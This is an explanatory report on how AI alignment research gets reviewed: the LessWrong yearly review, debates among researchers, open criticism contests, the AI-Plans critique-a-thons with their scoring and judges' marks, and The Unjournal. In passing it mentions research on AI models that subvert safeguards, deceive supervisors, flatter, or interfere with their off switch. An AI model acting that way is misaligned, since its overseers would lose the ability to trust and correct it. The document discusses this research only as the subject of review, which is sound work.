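Relying on the users with the most karma would be reasonable if they were also the best judges of the post. This is doubtful for technical alignment research, because people can earn karma by writing about anything. One voter admitted that the AI posts were often too technical for them to make an informed choice. Who votes can also change the result. Among the posts of 2020, a guide to Covid risk came first when all votes were counted, but users with at least 1,000 karma ranked Ajeya Cotra's draft report on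 AI timelines first.

### Participation, books and prizes

The first review had about 1,500 posts to consider, and the review of 2021 had 4,250. Users nominated 291 of the 2021 posts and 339 of the 2022 posts, according to *The LessWrong 2022 Review*. *The votes are in for the 2024 Review!* reports that users nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts from 2024. Of the nominated posts, 196 received at least one review and a positive vote total, and 50 won a place in the Best of LessWrong collection.

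Nominations roughly doubled between the 2022 and 2024 reviews, though the team may have counted them differently. Far fewer people took part in the later stages. In the 2024 review, 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted, but only 135 of the voters cast six or more votes. One review was enough to put a post on the final ballot, while a large conference gets several reviews for each paper.

The rewards have changed over the years. The team turned the best posts of 2018, 2019 and 2020 into books and gave prizes. The third book, *The Carving of Reality*, came out in August 2023, more than two and a half years after the last post it could include. For 2021 the team gave prizes but made no book. Winning posts from 2022 got artwork on their pages. The team has also awarded prizes for good reviews.

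### What a review can change

In the review of 2023's posts, one of the leading candidates was a paper on AI control, the study of how to use AI models safely even if they try to subvert the safeguards. One of its authors reviewed it with pride and noted that ICML, a large machine-learning conference, had accepted it for an oral presentation. John Wentworth reviewed it critically, and LessWrong now displays a line of his criticism beside the paper on its Best of LessWrong page.

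This gives readers more information than a conference acceptance does. The site does the same for other winning posts when a review has at least ten karma. Wentworth's review changed how the site presents the paper, but there is no sign that it changed the paper's rank.

Authors sometimes use the review to reconsider their own work. For the review of 2019's posts, Alex Turner rewrote his post on why AI systems might seek power. Another author had written a post criticising interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. In a later review on LessWrong, he wrote that new techniques had made him more hopeful about the field, though he still thought the post was right about the community's priorities. A referee reading the post before publication could not have considered the later results.

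### The call to review alignment posts

Oliver Habryka and Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team appealed for more reviews in *Review AI Alignment posts*, published on 10 January 2023. Many people in the field had told them they wanted more review. The post mentions DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, and staff at the funder Open Philanthropy.

The post gives two reasons for not having built something official. Alignment researchers didn't yet share basic assumptions, which made it hard to agree on standards of quality, and nobody on the team had time to maintain a new institution. The yearly review already had working software and many voters active in alignment, so it could serve as a "test bed and bandaid". Users had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021, about 30% of all nominations that year. The leading ones included *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report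 by the Alignment Research Center on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows.

Arnold had been thinking about a separate alignment review since the first yearly review. At that time he described four options for who should do the reviewing:

- Members of the Alignment Forum review only the work posted there. This is the simplest and least risky option, but much of the field's progress may happen elsewhere.
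- A new body, with members from many research groups, reviews the field from outside the Forum.
- The Forum hosts a review of all alignment research and persuades other groups to take part. Researchers who dislike online debate could just fill in a survey.
- The Forum reviews all alignment research by its own standards and seeks support only from its own members.

Arnold preferred the third. He was wary of ranking papers because a bad ranking could affect people's careers, and anxiety about this might keep groups away. He suggested asking for descriptions of the work instead of scores, and perhaps giving prizes a decade later, as the Nobel committees do.

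A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) objected to any review run by the Forum, arguing that the Forum mostly represented one of the field's two broad camps, the one close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The other camp contained nearly everyone else, and the researcher counted one of the more than ten people on OpenAI's safety team as part of the Forum. In the researcher's view, neither camp understood why the other's work was useful, so one camp's ratings of the other's papers would reveal little. Newcomers would believe the ratings anyway, because a formal review with a ranking looks more authoritative than a comment.

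Another commenter replied that anything published can mislead non-experts, and that the Forum's members would benefit from knowing which DeepMind papers to read. The CHAI researcher had little objection to such recommendations and was mainly worried about rankings and reviews. A panel drawn from both camps would avoid much of the bias, but the researcher expected most people outside the Forum to decide it wasn't worth their time. Someone else had suggested giving each large organisation a block of votes, which wouldn't help with this reluctance to take part.

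The 2023 trial was closest to the first option. The team accepted nominations of work from outside the site but hardly advertised this. For the review two years later, Arnold, writing as Raemon, announced a tool for importing papers from arXiv. This widened the range of work under review but left the choice of reviewers much the same.

### Would reviewers find anything?

Shah was the first to object to the call. He had often complained that alignment work was confused or stated its conclusions without arguing for them. But he thought that to fix this, reviewers "would have to be more epistemically competent than the post authors", meaning better at reasoning and weighing evidence. He didn't expect them to be. Shlegeris agreed.

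A commenter replied that reviewers only need to make *different* mistakes, which is logically correct. Suppose an argument has ten weak points and its author fixes eight. A weaker reasoner who would find only five of the ten can still expect to find one of the remaining two if their blind spots are unrelated to the author's, while a better reasoner who shares the author's blind spots may find neither.

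Shah accepted that he had overstated his point but still predicted that reviewers wouldn't catch much. He thought commenters on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum were not good at engaging with details, and most didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper. Reviewers also raise false alarms, which authors have to spend time answering. Shimi and his colleagues raised one when they misread Kokotajlo's claim about computing power.

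One of the organisers thought Shah's position was self-defeating, because if he and Shlegeris could see that other people's work was confused, they were presumably competent to review it. They might reasonably be too busy, but that is an objection about the time reviewing takes. The organiser also denied that the effort was pointless unless many others joined in, since one thoughtful review is useful by itself and people could do a little more each year.

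The reviews give Shah some support. One volunteer reviewer on the Alignment Forum spent about eight hours on a technical paper, half of them rereading it and earlier research, but warned that the subject was outside their own area of alignment and that they might have misunderstood some results. In January 2026 the organisers extended the month for writing reviews, explaining in *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 review* that the leading posts needed more thorough evaluation than they were getting, especially from critics. Careful criticism was still scarce three years after Shah's prediction, although that doesn't show that the reviewers missed errors.

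### Whether the work matters and whether it is right

One commenter proposed splitting each review in two. The first part would judge how important the work was and whether it addressed a central problem, and the second would check the details, including whether its method had flaws. The commenter thought academic referees did both, while people on alignment forums often judged importance but rarely checked details.

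Shah added that academic referees spend most of their effort on the details. To judge importance, they usually just check that a paper is new and deals with a problem their field already cares about. Alignment referees can't rely on such agreement, because researchers disagree about which problems matter. He feared that reviewers would repeat "the same old cruxes and disagreements" about whether a line of work was worth pursuing. A crux is a point on which someone's view depends.

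Shah explained the value of checking details by comparing it to AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue and a human judges. A good review puts readers closer to the judge's position, where they only have to assess flaws that someone else has pointed out, instead of having to find the flaws alone as a debater would. General reviews did little for Shah because he already knew the arguments, but they may do more for newcomers, and a yearly review has many readers who know less than he does.

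An organiser suggested checking a work's details soon after publication, before readers build on it, and judging its importance two years later, when that is easier. If that is right, LessWrong's schedule suits judging importance, the kind of review Shah found less useful. One reviewer of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, for example, had already discussed the report's technical content elsewhere and used the review for broader points, such as how well the report explained its ideas. Another reviewer, in the Alignment Forum's *Reviews (All Years)*, judged a post's central thesis wrong and complained that many people had already drawn confident but mistaken conclusions from it.

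### Reviews that repeat old arguments

The organiser who had answered Shah thought recording disagreement would be useful even if reviews couldn't resolve it, and suggested that the Forum could publish its highest-rated posts with short notes from researchers who thought them misguided. Shah replied that everyone already knew the field was divided, and that people could hope to find uncontroversial work only within one school of thought. He did see some use in marking which *technical* claims were disputed, since people often accept a paper's technical claims but disagree about whether it makes progress on alignment.

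Outsiders often don't know this, though everyone active in the field may. A funder who sees a post at the top of a ranking could easily assume that most experts endorse it. Wentworth's comment beside the AI control paper gives such a funder a reason to be more careful.

The commenter who had defended reviewers with different blind spots wanted researchers to address the disagreements more directly. The commenter suggested that if many researchers gave the opposing school a 5% to 25% chance of being largely right, perhaps some should spend six months only on trying to settle the question. Shah guessed that he had already spent about six months in total on such debates with many people. An organiser pointed to a published series of dialogues with members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had influenced many readers but hadn't really changed the participants' minds. The organiser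 found it plausible that success would take ten to a hundred times as much effort.

Another participant cited Aumann's agreement theorem as a reason to worry about the field's continued disagreement. Under the theorem, two rational people must assign a claim the same probability if they started from the same prior beliefs and their current probabilities are common knowledge. Alignment researchers don't meet those conditions, so their disagreement is less surprising than the participant suggested.

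Shah suggested studying which ways of reasoning tend to lead to the truth, and stating arguments more precisely so that people could find the specific claims they disagreed about. For example, he trusted analogies less than many colleagues did. He would use one to suggest a hypothesis, then check whether the underlying mechanism was the same. A reviewer could help by asking an author to replace an analogy with an explicit argument, though one round of review is unlikely to end a dispute between schools of thought.

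### Private and public feedback

Shah was already giving detailed feedback, mostly on papers and mostly in private. He estimated that making it public would take "maybe 10x more work", because he would have to explain his points to readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. He had also written several technical reviews as public comments in the previous six months, but doubted they were worth much to anyone except the authors.

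By his estimate, he could give private feedback to ten authors in the time it takes to write one public review. If each of the ten would gain as much as an author who is reviewed publicly, the public review is the better use of his time only if its readers together gain at least nine times as much as its author does. If each reader gains a fiftieth as much as the author, the review needs at least 450 readers. A review of a widely read post could reach that many, but a review of an obscure technical paper probably couldn't.

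The factor of ten is one person's guess, and it depends partly on how polished Shah thinks a public review should be. He could publish his notes to the author with a short introduction with much less effort, though outsiders would find them harder to follow. The calculation also leaves out newcomers who have nobody like Shah to send a draft to, but who can at least learn from public reviews what experts object to.

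Turner made a similar point when he reviewed a post by Katja Grace on whether human values are complex and fragile. He was sad to see so many private Google Docs full of careful discussion that nobody else would read. One organiser thought somebody should check every detail of a post before it entered a book of lasting work, and noted that this had sometimes happened in a private document before publication.

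### Farquhar's sketch of a journal

The AI safety researcher Seb Farquhar proposed the most concrete alternative in the thread, something closer to academic peer review. Farquhar said alignment researchers avoided existing venues for four reasons. Reviews were slow, with four months counting as a good turnaround. Few reviewers knew alignment, so authors received complaints about side issues. Many reviewers made little effort. And many alignment researchers had never learned to write the kind of paper that machine-learning conferences accept.

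He was skeptical when some people told him there was no problem because researchers already sent drafts to their peers and got comments on the Alignment Forum. He expected authors to ask for too little criticism from people who think differently, because it is uncomfortable to receive and hard to use. Since careful feedback is hard work, he also expected reviewers to offer too little of it. He worried about cliques whose members felt good about their own work and ignored outside concerns, and about researchers making serious logical mistakes because they felt rushed.

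He was considering a well-funded journal that would pay for thorough reviews. Authors could submit a Google Doc instead of a formatted paper. The journal would reject unsuitable papers within about a week, without sending them to reviewers, and return first reviews of the others within about two weeks. Reviewers would come from a pool of alignment experts and fill in a structured form, and the journal would rank papers by quality and significance. In his "dream version", people would also bet on each paper's eventual impact, and the journal would give more weight to reviews by people whose bets made money.

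Paying reviewers addresses Shah's worry about time better than appealing for volunteers, and choosing experts addresses his worry about machine-learning knowledge. The betting is harder to make work because somebody would have to decide what a paper's impact had been, probably years later, and researchers who disagree about its value now might still disagree then.

One participant objected that a separate journal would divide readers' attention. They preferred to pay for good reviews on LessWrong and turn the Alignment Forum into the journal. Researchers would write structured reviews, and the Forum would rank posts by the reviewers' ratings and by how often later posts linked to them. Ordinary upvotes wouldn't count, since many people cast them after reading little more than the title. Farquhar had once helped try to adapt OpenReview, a website conferences use for peer review, along similar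 lines. The project grew too complicated for the little engineering time available, and he thought starting something new would be easier.

Another commenter had heard several people propose journals and conferences, but none had happened, mostly because those people were busy. The organisers of the ILIAD conference later tried paying reviewers for its proceedings, and in 2026 the founders of *An Alignment Journal* also promised to pay theirs.

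## Open calls for criticism and the AI-Plans critique-a-thons, from 2022

Shah doubted that most forum commenters could review alignment research well, and Farquhar wanted to pay experts to do it. A cheaper approach is to invite criticism from anyone. Organisers tried this twice in 2022, once with large prizes and once with none. In 2023, a small project called AI-Plans began holding critique-a-thons, with established researchers among the judges.

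### Two open calls in 2022

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. In 2022 some of its organisers ran a contest for criticism of the movement's ideas and institutions. They received 341 submissions and split $120,000 among 31 of them. The judges cast nearly 800 votes, or just over two per submission on average, although every entry that won $5,000 or more got at least four.

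Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for reviewing Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines, from which Kokotajlo took his figure of 12 orders of magnitude. Cotra had used the computation evolution performed as a rough upper limit on what developers would need. Lin objected that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that is small enough to search efficiently and includes one that could scale to AGI. Without such a set, developers could use as much computation as evolution did and still find no such design. One judge later wrote that they had become less convinced by this part of Cotra's report. Haydn Belfield won $5,000 for a historical essay warning that well-meaning people may convince themselves they are in a race to build AGI. Neither winner was reviewing a proposal for aligning AI.

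The clearest effect came outside AI. Three critics argued that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had overestimated the value of deworming programmes because it didn't allow enough for their benefits fading over time. GiveWell agreed that a correction would lower its estimate, and said that an earlier correction would have redirected $2–8 million in grants. GiveWell publishes its calculations, so critics can change one input and see how the estimate changes, but few alignment plans offer anything comparable.

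The other call offered no prize. OpenAI had published its approach to alignment, which relied on building AI systems to help with alignment research. Around the start of December 2022, Rob, a colleague of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. He praised OpenAI for publishing a plan at all and passed on a challenge from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky and Soares were thinking of writing up their objections to the plan, and they wanted readers to write their own first, well enough to make MIRI's superfluous. Readers were to mark any point they had heard from someone at MIRI, since the aim was to find out whether the field would notice a fatal flaw without MIRI's help.

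One commenter spent about two hours on a reply with a dozen points. The main complaint was that OpenAI had no way to notice if one of the assumptions it relied on failed, such as the assumption that it would get clear warnings before anything went fatally wrong. The commenter wanted OpenAI to state its assumptions, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and set up a procedure for changing course. The commenter also argued that AI that could help with alignment research would probably speed up work on more capable AI too.

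The commenter said that three of the points were their own and that three others came fairly directly from MIRI. They could not say where most of the rest came from, because they had read most of what MIRI had published. Other regular readers of the forum were probably in the same position, so the challenge was a poor test of whether the field could manage without MIRI.

The challenge did produce criticism, with at least four posts about OpenAI's plan linking to it by the end of January 2023. Another critique, *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, thanks the team and its leader Jan Leike for their openness, then argues that the plan doesn't adequately address several problems. Someone who called the plan "our approach" thanked Rob and the commenters, asked for more critiques, and wrote a longer post explaining their optimism. There is no sign that OpenAI changed the plan in response.

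Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about how Rob had handled his own criticism of Anthropic and DeepMind. He had written that they seemed to have no alignment plan, without showing either company a draft, and admitted that this might be mistaken or out of date. One commenter thought a quick check with the companies could have added a lot. Another replied that expecting critics to do this doubles or triples the work of writing about an organisation, and had already stopped people from saying important things. Shimi and his colleagues would probably have avoided misreading Kokotajlo if they had shown him their review first, but many critics would give up if they had to negotiate with a company.

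The commenter who wanted the check also doubted that forums could produce serious reviews of difficult work except by luck, because each one takes one person a lot of time and dedication. AI-Plans tried to get people to put in that time with a fixed format, a deadline and a small chance of winning money.

### How AI-Plans scores a plan

Kabir Kumar founded AI-Plans, a website where anyone can post an alignment plan or criticise one. It uses "alignment plan" for any paper or post that proposes a way to make advanced AI safe or aligned. Each critique describes either a strength, meaning a reason to think the plan would help solve alignment, or a vulnerability, meaning a reason to think it wouldn't. According to AI-Plans, users vote on the critiques and never directly on the plans, and votes from more trusted users count for more, much as karma works on LessWrong. The site then ranks the plans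 by

score = (sum of the scores of strength critiques) − (sum of the scores of vulnerability critiques).

A plan's author can pick critiques to address and post a new version. The organisers reasoned that writing a critique is easier than writing a plan, and voting on a critique is easier still, so a few plans could attract a lot of feedback. They were right about the effort involved, but someone can vote in a few seconds without knowing whether the critique is correct.

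The formula also makes a plan's score depend on how many critiques it receives, a problem that better voters wouldn't fix. Take a hypothetical case in which users have the same opinion of two plans, so that every strength critique scores 4 and every vulnerability critique scores 6. The obscure plan has one critique of each kind and scores 4 − 6 = −2. The famous plan has ten of each and scores 40 − 60 = −20. It ranks far below the obscure plan only because more people wrote about it. If the strengths had scored 6 and the vulnerabilities 4, the famous plan would have ranked far above the obscure one, with 20 points to 2.

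Ranking by average score per critique would tie the two plans at −1. But a plan with only one critique would then be ranked on that critique alone.

Adding up scores also lets small strengths outweigh a fatal flaw. A plan with one vulnerability scored at 20 and six strengths scored at 5 each gets +10, even if the vulnerability means the plan can't work. Two critics who describe the same flaw in different words can count it twice. And if the site applies the formula as stated, a vulnerability critique that users vote down to −3 leaves the plan's score 3 points higher than if no one had posted the critique.

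In January 2024 AI-Plans reported more than 100 plans and more than 150 critiques. It had counted over 180 plans the previous autumn, so there may have been fewer critiques than plans. With so few critiques, a plan's rank probably depended more on who had happened to read it than on its quality. The critiques could still be useful to readers who ignored the ranking.

### The critique-a-thons of August and September 2023

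The first critique-a-thon ran for ten days from 1 August 2023. AI-Plans offered $500, split into prizes of $200, $125, $75, $50 and $50. Critics had to represent the plan correctly, identify a precise problem, support it with reasoning or evidence, and write clearly with little jargon. They also got credit for raising issues that others had not. The announced judges were Kumar, members of his team, a master's student in theoretical computer science and some alignment researchers.

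Kumar later asked on LessWrong for more people to judge 11 final critiques, which participants had refined from more than 40. Peter Park, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, and Aishwarya G, who taught AI governance courses, had already helped. Kumar did not name the event, but AI-Plans counted over 40 submissions for the first event and over 70 for the second, so the 11 finalists almost certainly came from the first, in August.

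The second event, in September, had $1,000 in prizes and a more elaborate method, which AI-Plans laid out in stages:

- On 17 and 18 September, participants improved a list of common vulnerabilities left over from August and drew up a matching list of strengths.
- From 19 to 21 September, each participant chose a few plans and gave each up to five labels from the lists. They had to cite evidence from the plan and state their confidence in each label as a percentage.
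- On 22 and 23 September, they worked in pairs. One argued that a label fitted the plan and the other argued that it didn't, and the next day they swapped sides. They then wrote a summary of where they had ended up.
- On 24 and 25 September, they repeated this with new partners and pointed out faults in each other's reasoning.

Experts then had two weeks to judge the results. Swapping sides is a sensible way to handle unequal knowledge, because a participant who hears a new argument can use it the next day and see how the other person answers. The lists give newcomers somewhere to start, but they also encourage critics to look for familiar faults, and a serious flaw unique to one plan won't be on any list.

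The more than 110 submissions that AI-Plans reported in autumn 2023 are therefore the total for August and September. The organisers also said that submissions had grown by 75% "with each round", but there had been only two rounds, so the growth was a single increase, from about 40 to about 70.

### The December event

The third critique-a-thon took place from 16 to 18 December 2023, again with $1,000 in prizes. AI-Plans set aside $200 for the people who added the most critiques to the site by the first evening, not counting those that users had voted below zero. The remaining $800 was for critiques that participants wrote up after two days of debate in pairs. Paying for volume was an odd choice because the site ranks plans by adding up critiques, so anyone trying to win could change the ranking just by writing many critiques of a few plans.

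The judges were better known than before. They included Soares, Park, DeepMind researcher Ramana Kumar, an anonymous researcher at a major lab, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who headed the AI unit of the French organisation EffiSciences. Kabir Kumar, writing on LessWrong as Iknownothing, said that Robert Miles, known for his videos about AI safety, would also judge some critiques for communication. Park and Segerie also advised AI-Plans, so the panel was not entirely independent of the organisers.

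AI-Plans' *Review of Alignment Plan Critiques* gives the judges' marks and comments for 15 critiques of eight plans. The judges didn't know who had written the critiques. Most judges gave one mark out of ten for accuracy and another for communication, but Soares usually gave a single mark. The judges didn't give a separate mark for novelty, which was one of the August criteria.

Lorenzo Venieri came first. NicholasKees and janus came second with a critique of *Cyborgism*, a forum post about people using language models to extend their own thinking in alignment research. Momom2 and AIPanic came third.

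### Two prize-winning critiques

Venieri wrote about a DeepMind paper on training language models to follow human preferences. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. Developers then use these comparisons to train a reward model to score answers, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The method makes two approximations. It replaces comparisons between answers with a separate score for each answer, and it assumes the reward model will still score sensibly when the language model produces answers unlike the ones people compared.

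A later method, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, which removes the second approximation. The DeepMind paper showed that the first approximation can still lead the model to fit the comparisons too closely and drift far from its starting point, despite a penalty meant to prevent this. RLHF is less prone to this problem because its reward model fits the comparisons imperfectly, which accidentally keeps the penalty effective. The paper proposed a method called IPO that avoids both approximations and lets developers control the drift.

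After explaining this, Venieri compared IPO with a published list of RLHF's problems. He thought IPO might reduce some of the bad habits that reinforcement learning encourages, such as flattery, but would probably make the learned preferences harder to examine. RLHF has a single-purpose reward model that researchers can examine, whereas IPO's preferences are somewhere inside a large general-purpose model. He added that IPO has all of RLHF's difficulties with collecting human feedback, such as representing a diverse society.

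Ramana Kumar gave this critique 9 for accuracy, Park gave it 8.5, and the anonymous judge gave it 5, writing that it contained a lot of useful information but also "several false or ungrounded claims". Soares called it a fine but "myopic" summary of the pros and cons that said little about whether the method would help with AI that could kill everyone. His description seems fair, because most of the critique explains the paper and places it among earlier work, which is useful to a reader but doesn't test whether the paper is right.

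Momom2 and AIPanic wrote something closer to a referee's report. They reviewed OpenAI's paper on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model labels the data used to train a stronger one. The experiment stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They praised the paper's restraint and the way it gave others to test ideas. They objected that chess, one of the test tasks, was too narrow to be relevant, and that some test material had probably leaked into the models' training data. They also pointed out that an extra term in the training favoured simple interpretations of what the weaker model intended. This assumes that the stronger model can learn the intention more easily than the weaker model's particular mistakes.

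Soares thought the critics were wrong about chess and gave them 2 out of 10. He wanted to know which of the hard problems the method might help with and which it would struggle with. The anonymous judge complained that the critics were far too pessimistic and had overlooked the paper's most striking result, that the stronger model did not simply copy the weaker one's errors. Ramana Kumar gave them 9 for both accuracy and communication.

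A losing critique of the same paper, by Tetraspace, came closer to what Soares wanted. Tetraspace imagined that the stronger model might learn either to report what it believes or to report what its supervisor would believe. Both produce the same answers whenever the supervisor can judge correctly, so training on those answers can't distinguish between them. They differ only on questions the supervisor gets wrong, which are the ones that matter. Tetraspace argued that the plan therefore also had to assume that deception is always harder to bring out in training than honesty.

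Soares gave Tetraspace's critique a 3, slightly more than he gave the prize-winning one. Segerie found Tetraspace's critique unclear, and the anonymous judge thought it relied on vague concepts. Its mean score was 3.6, compared with 6.3 for Momom2 and AIPanic's. Tetraspace raised a more important question but explained it badly, and under this marking scheme a bad explanation can lower a score as much as inaccuracy.

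### What the marks measured

For five of the critiques, the judges' marks were as follows. Where there are two numbers, accuracy comes before communication.

| Critique | R. Kumar | Park | Segerie | Soares | Anonymous | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venieri, on IPO | 9, 9 | 8.5, 9 | 8, 5 | 5 | 5, 9 | 7.5 |
| NicholasKees and janus, on *Cyborgism* | – | 9.5, 9 | 7, 4 | 5 | – | 6.9 |
| Alvin, on path-specific objectives (B) | 8.5, 8 | 9, 6 | – | 2 | – | 6.7 |
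| Alvin, on path-specific objectives (A) | 8, 6 | 8, 8 | – | 2 | – | 6.4 |
| Momom2 and AIPanic, on weak-to-strong generalisation | 9, 9 | – | 7, 7 | 2 | 4, 6 | 6.3 |

AI-Plans awarded third place to Momom2 and AIPanic for "the third highest mean score". But a participant called Alvin had two critiques with higher means, both about a DeepMind and Oxford proposal for removing an AI system's incentive to interfere with things like its off switch. Alvin also had a higher average across all critiques, with 5.6 from 18 marks for four critiques, compared with 5.4 from 12 marks for Momom2 and AIPanic's two. The organisers may have had a reason, but they did not give one with the results.

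The means are also hard to compare because different judges marked different critiques. Soares was by far the harshest, with an average of 2.5 over the 14 critiques he marked, so an entry did better if he skipped it. For example, he marked only one of the two critiques of Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper. He also gave one mark where a colleague gave two, so his judgment had half the weight. Without his marks, Alvin's critique of a paper on provably safe AI would have come first, with a mean of 8.25 from a single judge, against 7.8 for Venieri. It would be fairer to have every judge mark every finalist, or at least to adjust for how harsh each judge is.

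The judges also disagreed about what accuracy meant. Alvin criticised a paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who want developers to prove mathematically that AI systems are safe. He argued that a proof applies only to a simplified description of the world, and gave the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. A proof that covered only the software would not rule out this attack. Segerie gave the critique 8.5 for accuracy. Soares gave it 0 because he thought the right objection was that nothing anyone could prove about a capable AGI program would convince us it was safe.

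Soares's objection may well be deeper, but it doesn't make Alvin's false. Soares seems to have been marking whether the critic had found the most important problem, while Segerie marked whether the stated problem was real. The argument about LessWrong's yearly review involved the same distinction between importance and correctness. AI-Plans averaged the two kinds of judgement into one number.

Another difficulty is that some of the papers are not really plans. A 2018 paper used simulations to study how pointless social rules can help a group tell whether its important rules will be enforced. Two participants complained that it ignored deceptive agents. Segerie replied to one of them that this probably missed the point of the paper. Participants use the form to judge whether a paper would solve alignment, but most papers don't claim to.

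Conflicts of interest got uneven treatment. Park declined to mark the critique of Tegmark's paper because Tegmark was his mentor, and he declined another because it relied on a paper he had co-written. But AI-Plans credits NicholasKees and janus with both *Cyborgism* and the critique of it that came second. Authors can be excellent critics of their own work, and Park found this critique very comprehensive, but they are the people least likely to find what they have overlooked. The judges could not take this into account because the judging was anonymous.

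### Whether anyone changed a plan

Before the December event, AI-Plans promised to pass the key points on to the researchers whose plans participants criticised. None of them is known to have replied to a winning critique or revised a plan because of one. Some may have done so privately, but large companies had written five of the eight plans in the December results, alone or with a university, and their researchers had little reason to follow a small website.

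The organisers of AI-Plans made stronger claims. They wrote that researchers at DeepMind, xAI, Berkeley, MIT and Cambridge had expressed interest in the site, that people had used it to find papers and get feedback on their plans, and that it had already been useful to several alignment researchers. They also said it had been the first to publish detailed critiques of OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper. Such speed is an advantage over journals. The claims about interest are hard to assess without names, and expressing interest requires no commitment.

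Most outside comments came from people who supported the project on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects. Austin Chen approved the January 2024 proposal, saying that the design of the AI-Plans site had improved and that he liked the choice of judges. He counted Tetraspace among the judges, but Kumar explained that Tetraspace was a participant. Greg Colbourn supported the project because he thought AI-Plans showed that there were basically no viable plans for avoiding doom if AGI came soon, which was why he wanted a pause in AI development.

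Colbourn's conclusion that no plan is viable doesn't follow from a list of vulnerabilities. AI-Plans invited people to find something wrong with every plan and gave prizes to those who did it well, so it would have collected objections to good plans too. Someone would also have to show that the objections are correct and that the plans' authors can't answer them.

### From critiques to hackathons

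AI-Plans ran on very little money. The organisation AI Safety Strategy paid for the August prizes. A private donor gave £4,000 (about $5,000). Of this, $2,000 covered the September and December prizes, and the rest went into the website. In autumn 2023 AI-Plans asked for another $10,000, mostly to pay developers. By January 2024, according to AI-Plans, six developers had joined and were rebuilding the site. They planned to let users criticise individual critiques, which could help with mistaken ones, and annotate plans without opening an account elsewhere.

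The organisers planned to hold a critique-a-thon every two months, but the one in December 2023 appears to have been the last. *AI-Plans (website)* (Kumar, 2024) is a list of forum posts about the project that Kumar began in January 2024. Ten months later, it still contained nothing newer than the December results. The list is incomplete, however, as it omits an "AI Law-a-Thon" that he had announced on LessWrong.

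The later events mostly asked participants to produce something new. In AI-Plans' two-week *AI & Liability Ideathon*, which began on 7 December 2024, teams of lawyers, researchers and developers wrote proposals on who should be liable for harm caused by AI. AI-Plans said that the best three would be chosen by peer review after a presentation evening, and listed 32 people as attending.

From 25 January to 2 February 2025, AI-Plans held a hackathon on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves by the values its developers intended. The organisers wanted tests that could distinguish a model that holds those values from one that only repeats them. Participants needed basic Python and a general idea of how neural networks are trained, and could learn the rest during the week. A second hackathon followed that spring, and the organisers counted more than 150 sign-ups for each. They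 say that several teams wrote a full paper within a week and that one of those teams later presented at ICML.

AI-Plans also held a hybrid weekend in London where lawyers and technical experts worked together on cases of harm caused by AI. AI-Plans' *AI Safety Law-a-thon* reports that over 45 lawyers signed up within two days and that the organisers were short of technical people. AI-Plans' *AI Safety Law-a-Thon* puts attendance at 140. Before the event, a commenter with a legal background saw no reading list and feared that it would be "just a nice social". Katalina, one of the organisers, replied in *AI Safety Law-a-Thon* that confirmed participants would get preparatory materials, and cited the judges of the December 2023 critique-a-thon as evidence of AI-Plans' record.

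The most ambitious event was the Moonshot Alignment Program, a five-week research course planned to start on 2 August 2025. Its 11 volunteer organisers received 298 applications. Participants were to work ten hours a week on one of five tracks, which included the mathematical theory of agents, training methods based on the neuroscience of moral judgement, and better ways to train models on human preferences. The number of available mentors limits how many people most such programmes can accept. Instead of relying on mentors, AI-Plans interviewed senior researchers and wrote research guides, hoping to support many more participants. In the fourth week, teams were to criticise their methods and try to break their own tests.

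That week is what remains of the critique-a-thon, and it may be a better setting for criticism. A team that tries to break its own test can fix it the next day, whereas the critics of 2023 wrote about papers whose authors probably never saw the critiques. But a team brings its own blind spots to the criticism, and none of this checks anyone else's research.

### Training newcomers and checking research

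AI-Plans had always wanted to give alignment researchers faster feedback and to make the field easier to enter. In its January 2024 funding proposal, it promised both, along with badges and a leaderboard that newcomers could use as credentials.

The critique-a-thons were probably better at training. Participants had to read a technical paper closely, argue both for and against a claim about it, and write up the result. Some then got comments from Soares or a researcher at a major lab, which newcomers without contacts could hardly get otherwise. When Soares gave low marks, he often included the questions he would have asked instead. However, nobody tracked whether participants went on to do good research, and those who did well might have entered the field anyway.

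The events were weaker as a check on research. In several cases the judges identified the problem more clearly than the critic did. Soares stated his objection to provable safety in one sentence, and the anonymous judge immediately named the result that Momom2 and AIPanic had neglected. The organisers had persuaded busy experts to read about alignment plans, but asked them to mark essays. If the aim was to check the plans, the experts might have better spent those hours reviewing them directly, which is how The Unjournal uses its paid experts.

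But experts might not have agreed to that, because refereeing a paper takes much longer than marking a page of criticism, and AI-Plans had little to offer them. Its prizes for all three events totaled $2,500, an eighth of what Lin alone won for her review of Cotra's report. The first two events still drew more than 110 submissions, and some of the December critiques, like Tetraspace's, raised questions that an author ought to answer.

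The organisers could have had more of the critiques checked with almost no extra work. They could have sent each finalist's critique to the plan's author before the judging and published any reply. They could also have asked judges to identify the claims they thought were false. A researcher at a major lab thought several claims in Venieri's critique were false, but readers don't know which ones.

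## The Unjournal and paid evaluation of work already public

The Unjournal pays experts to referee research that is already public, then publishes their reports. The nonprofit started in mid-2022 and is led by David Reinstein. It does not publish the papers themselves, and authors can still submit them to journals. Most of its evaluations cover economics and other quantitative social science, and very few concern AI, but it is the fullest working example of post-publication review near the alignment field. It has several features Farquhar wanted in 2023, including paid reviewers and a structured form.

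### Choosing a paper and telling its authors

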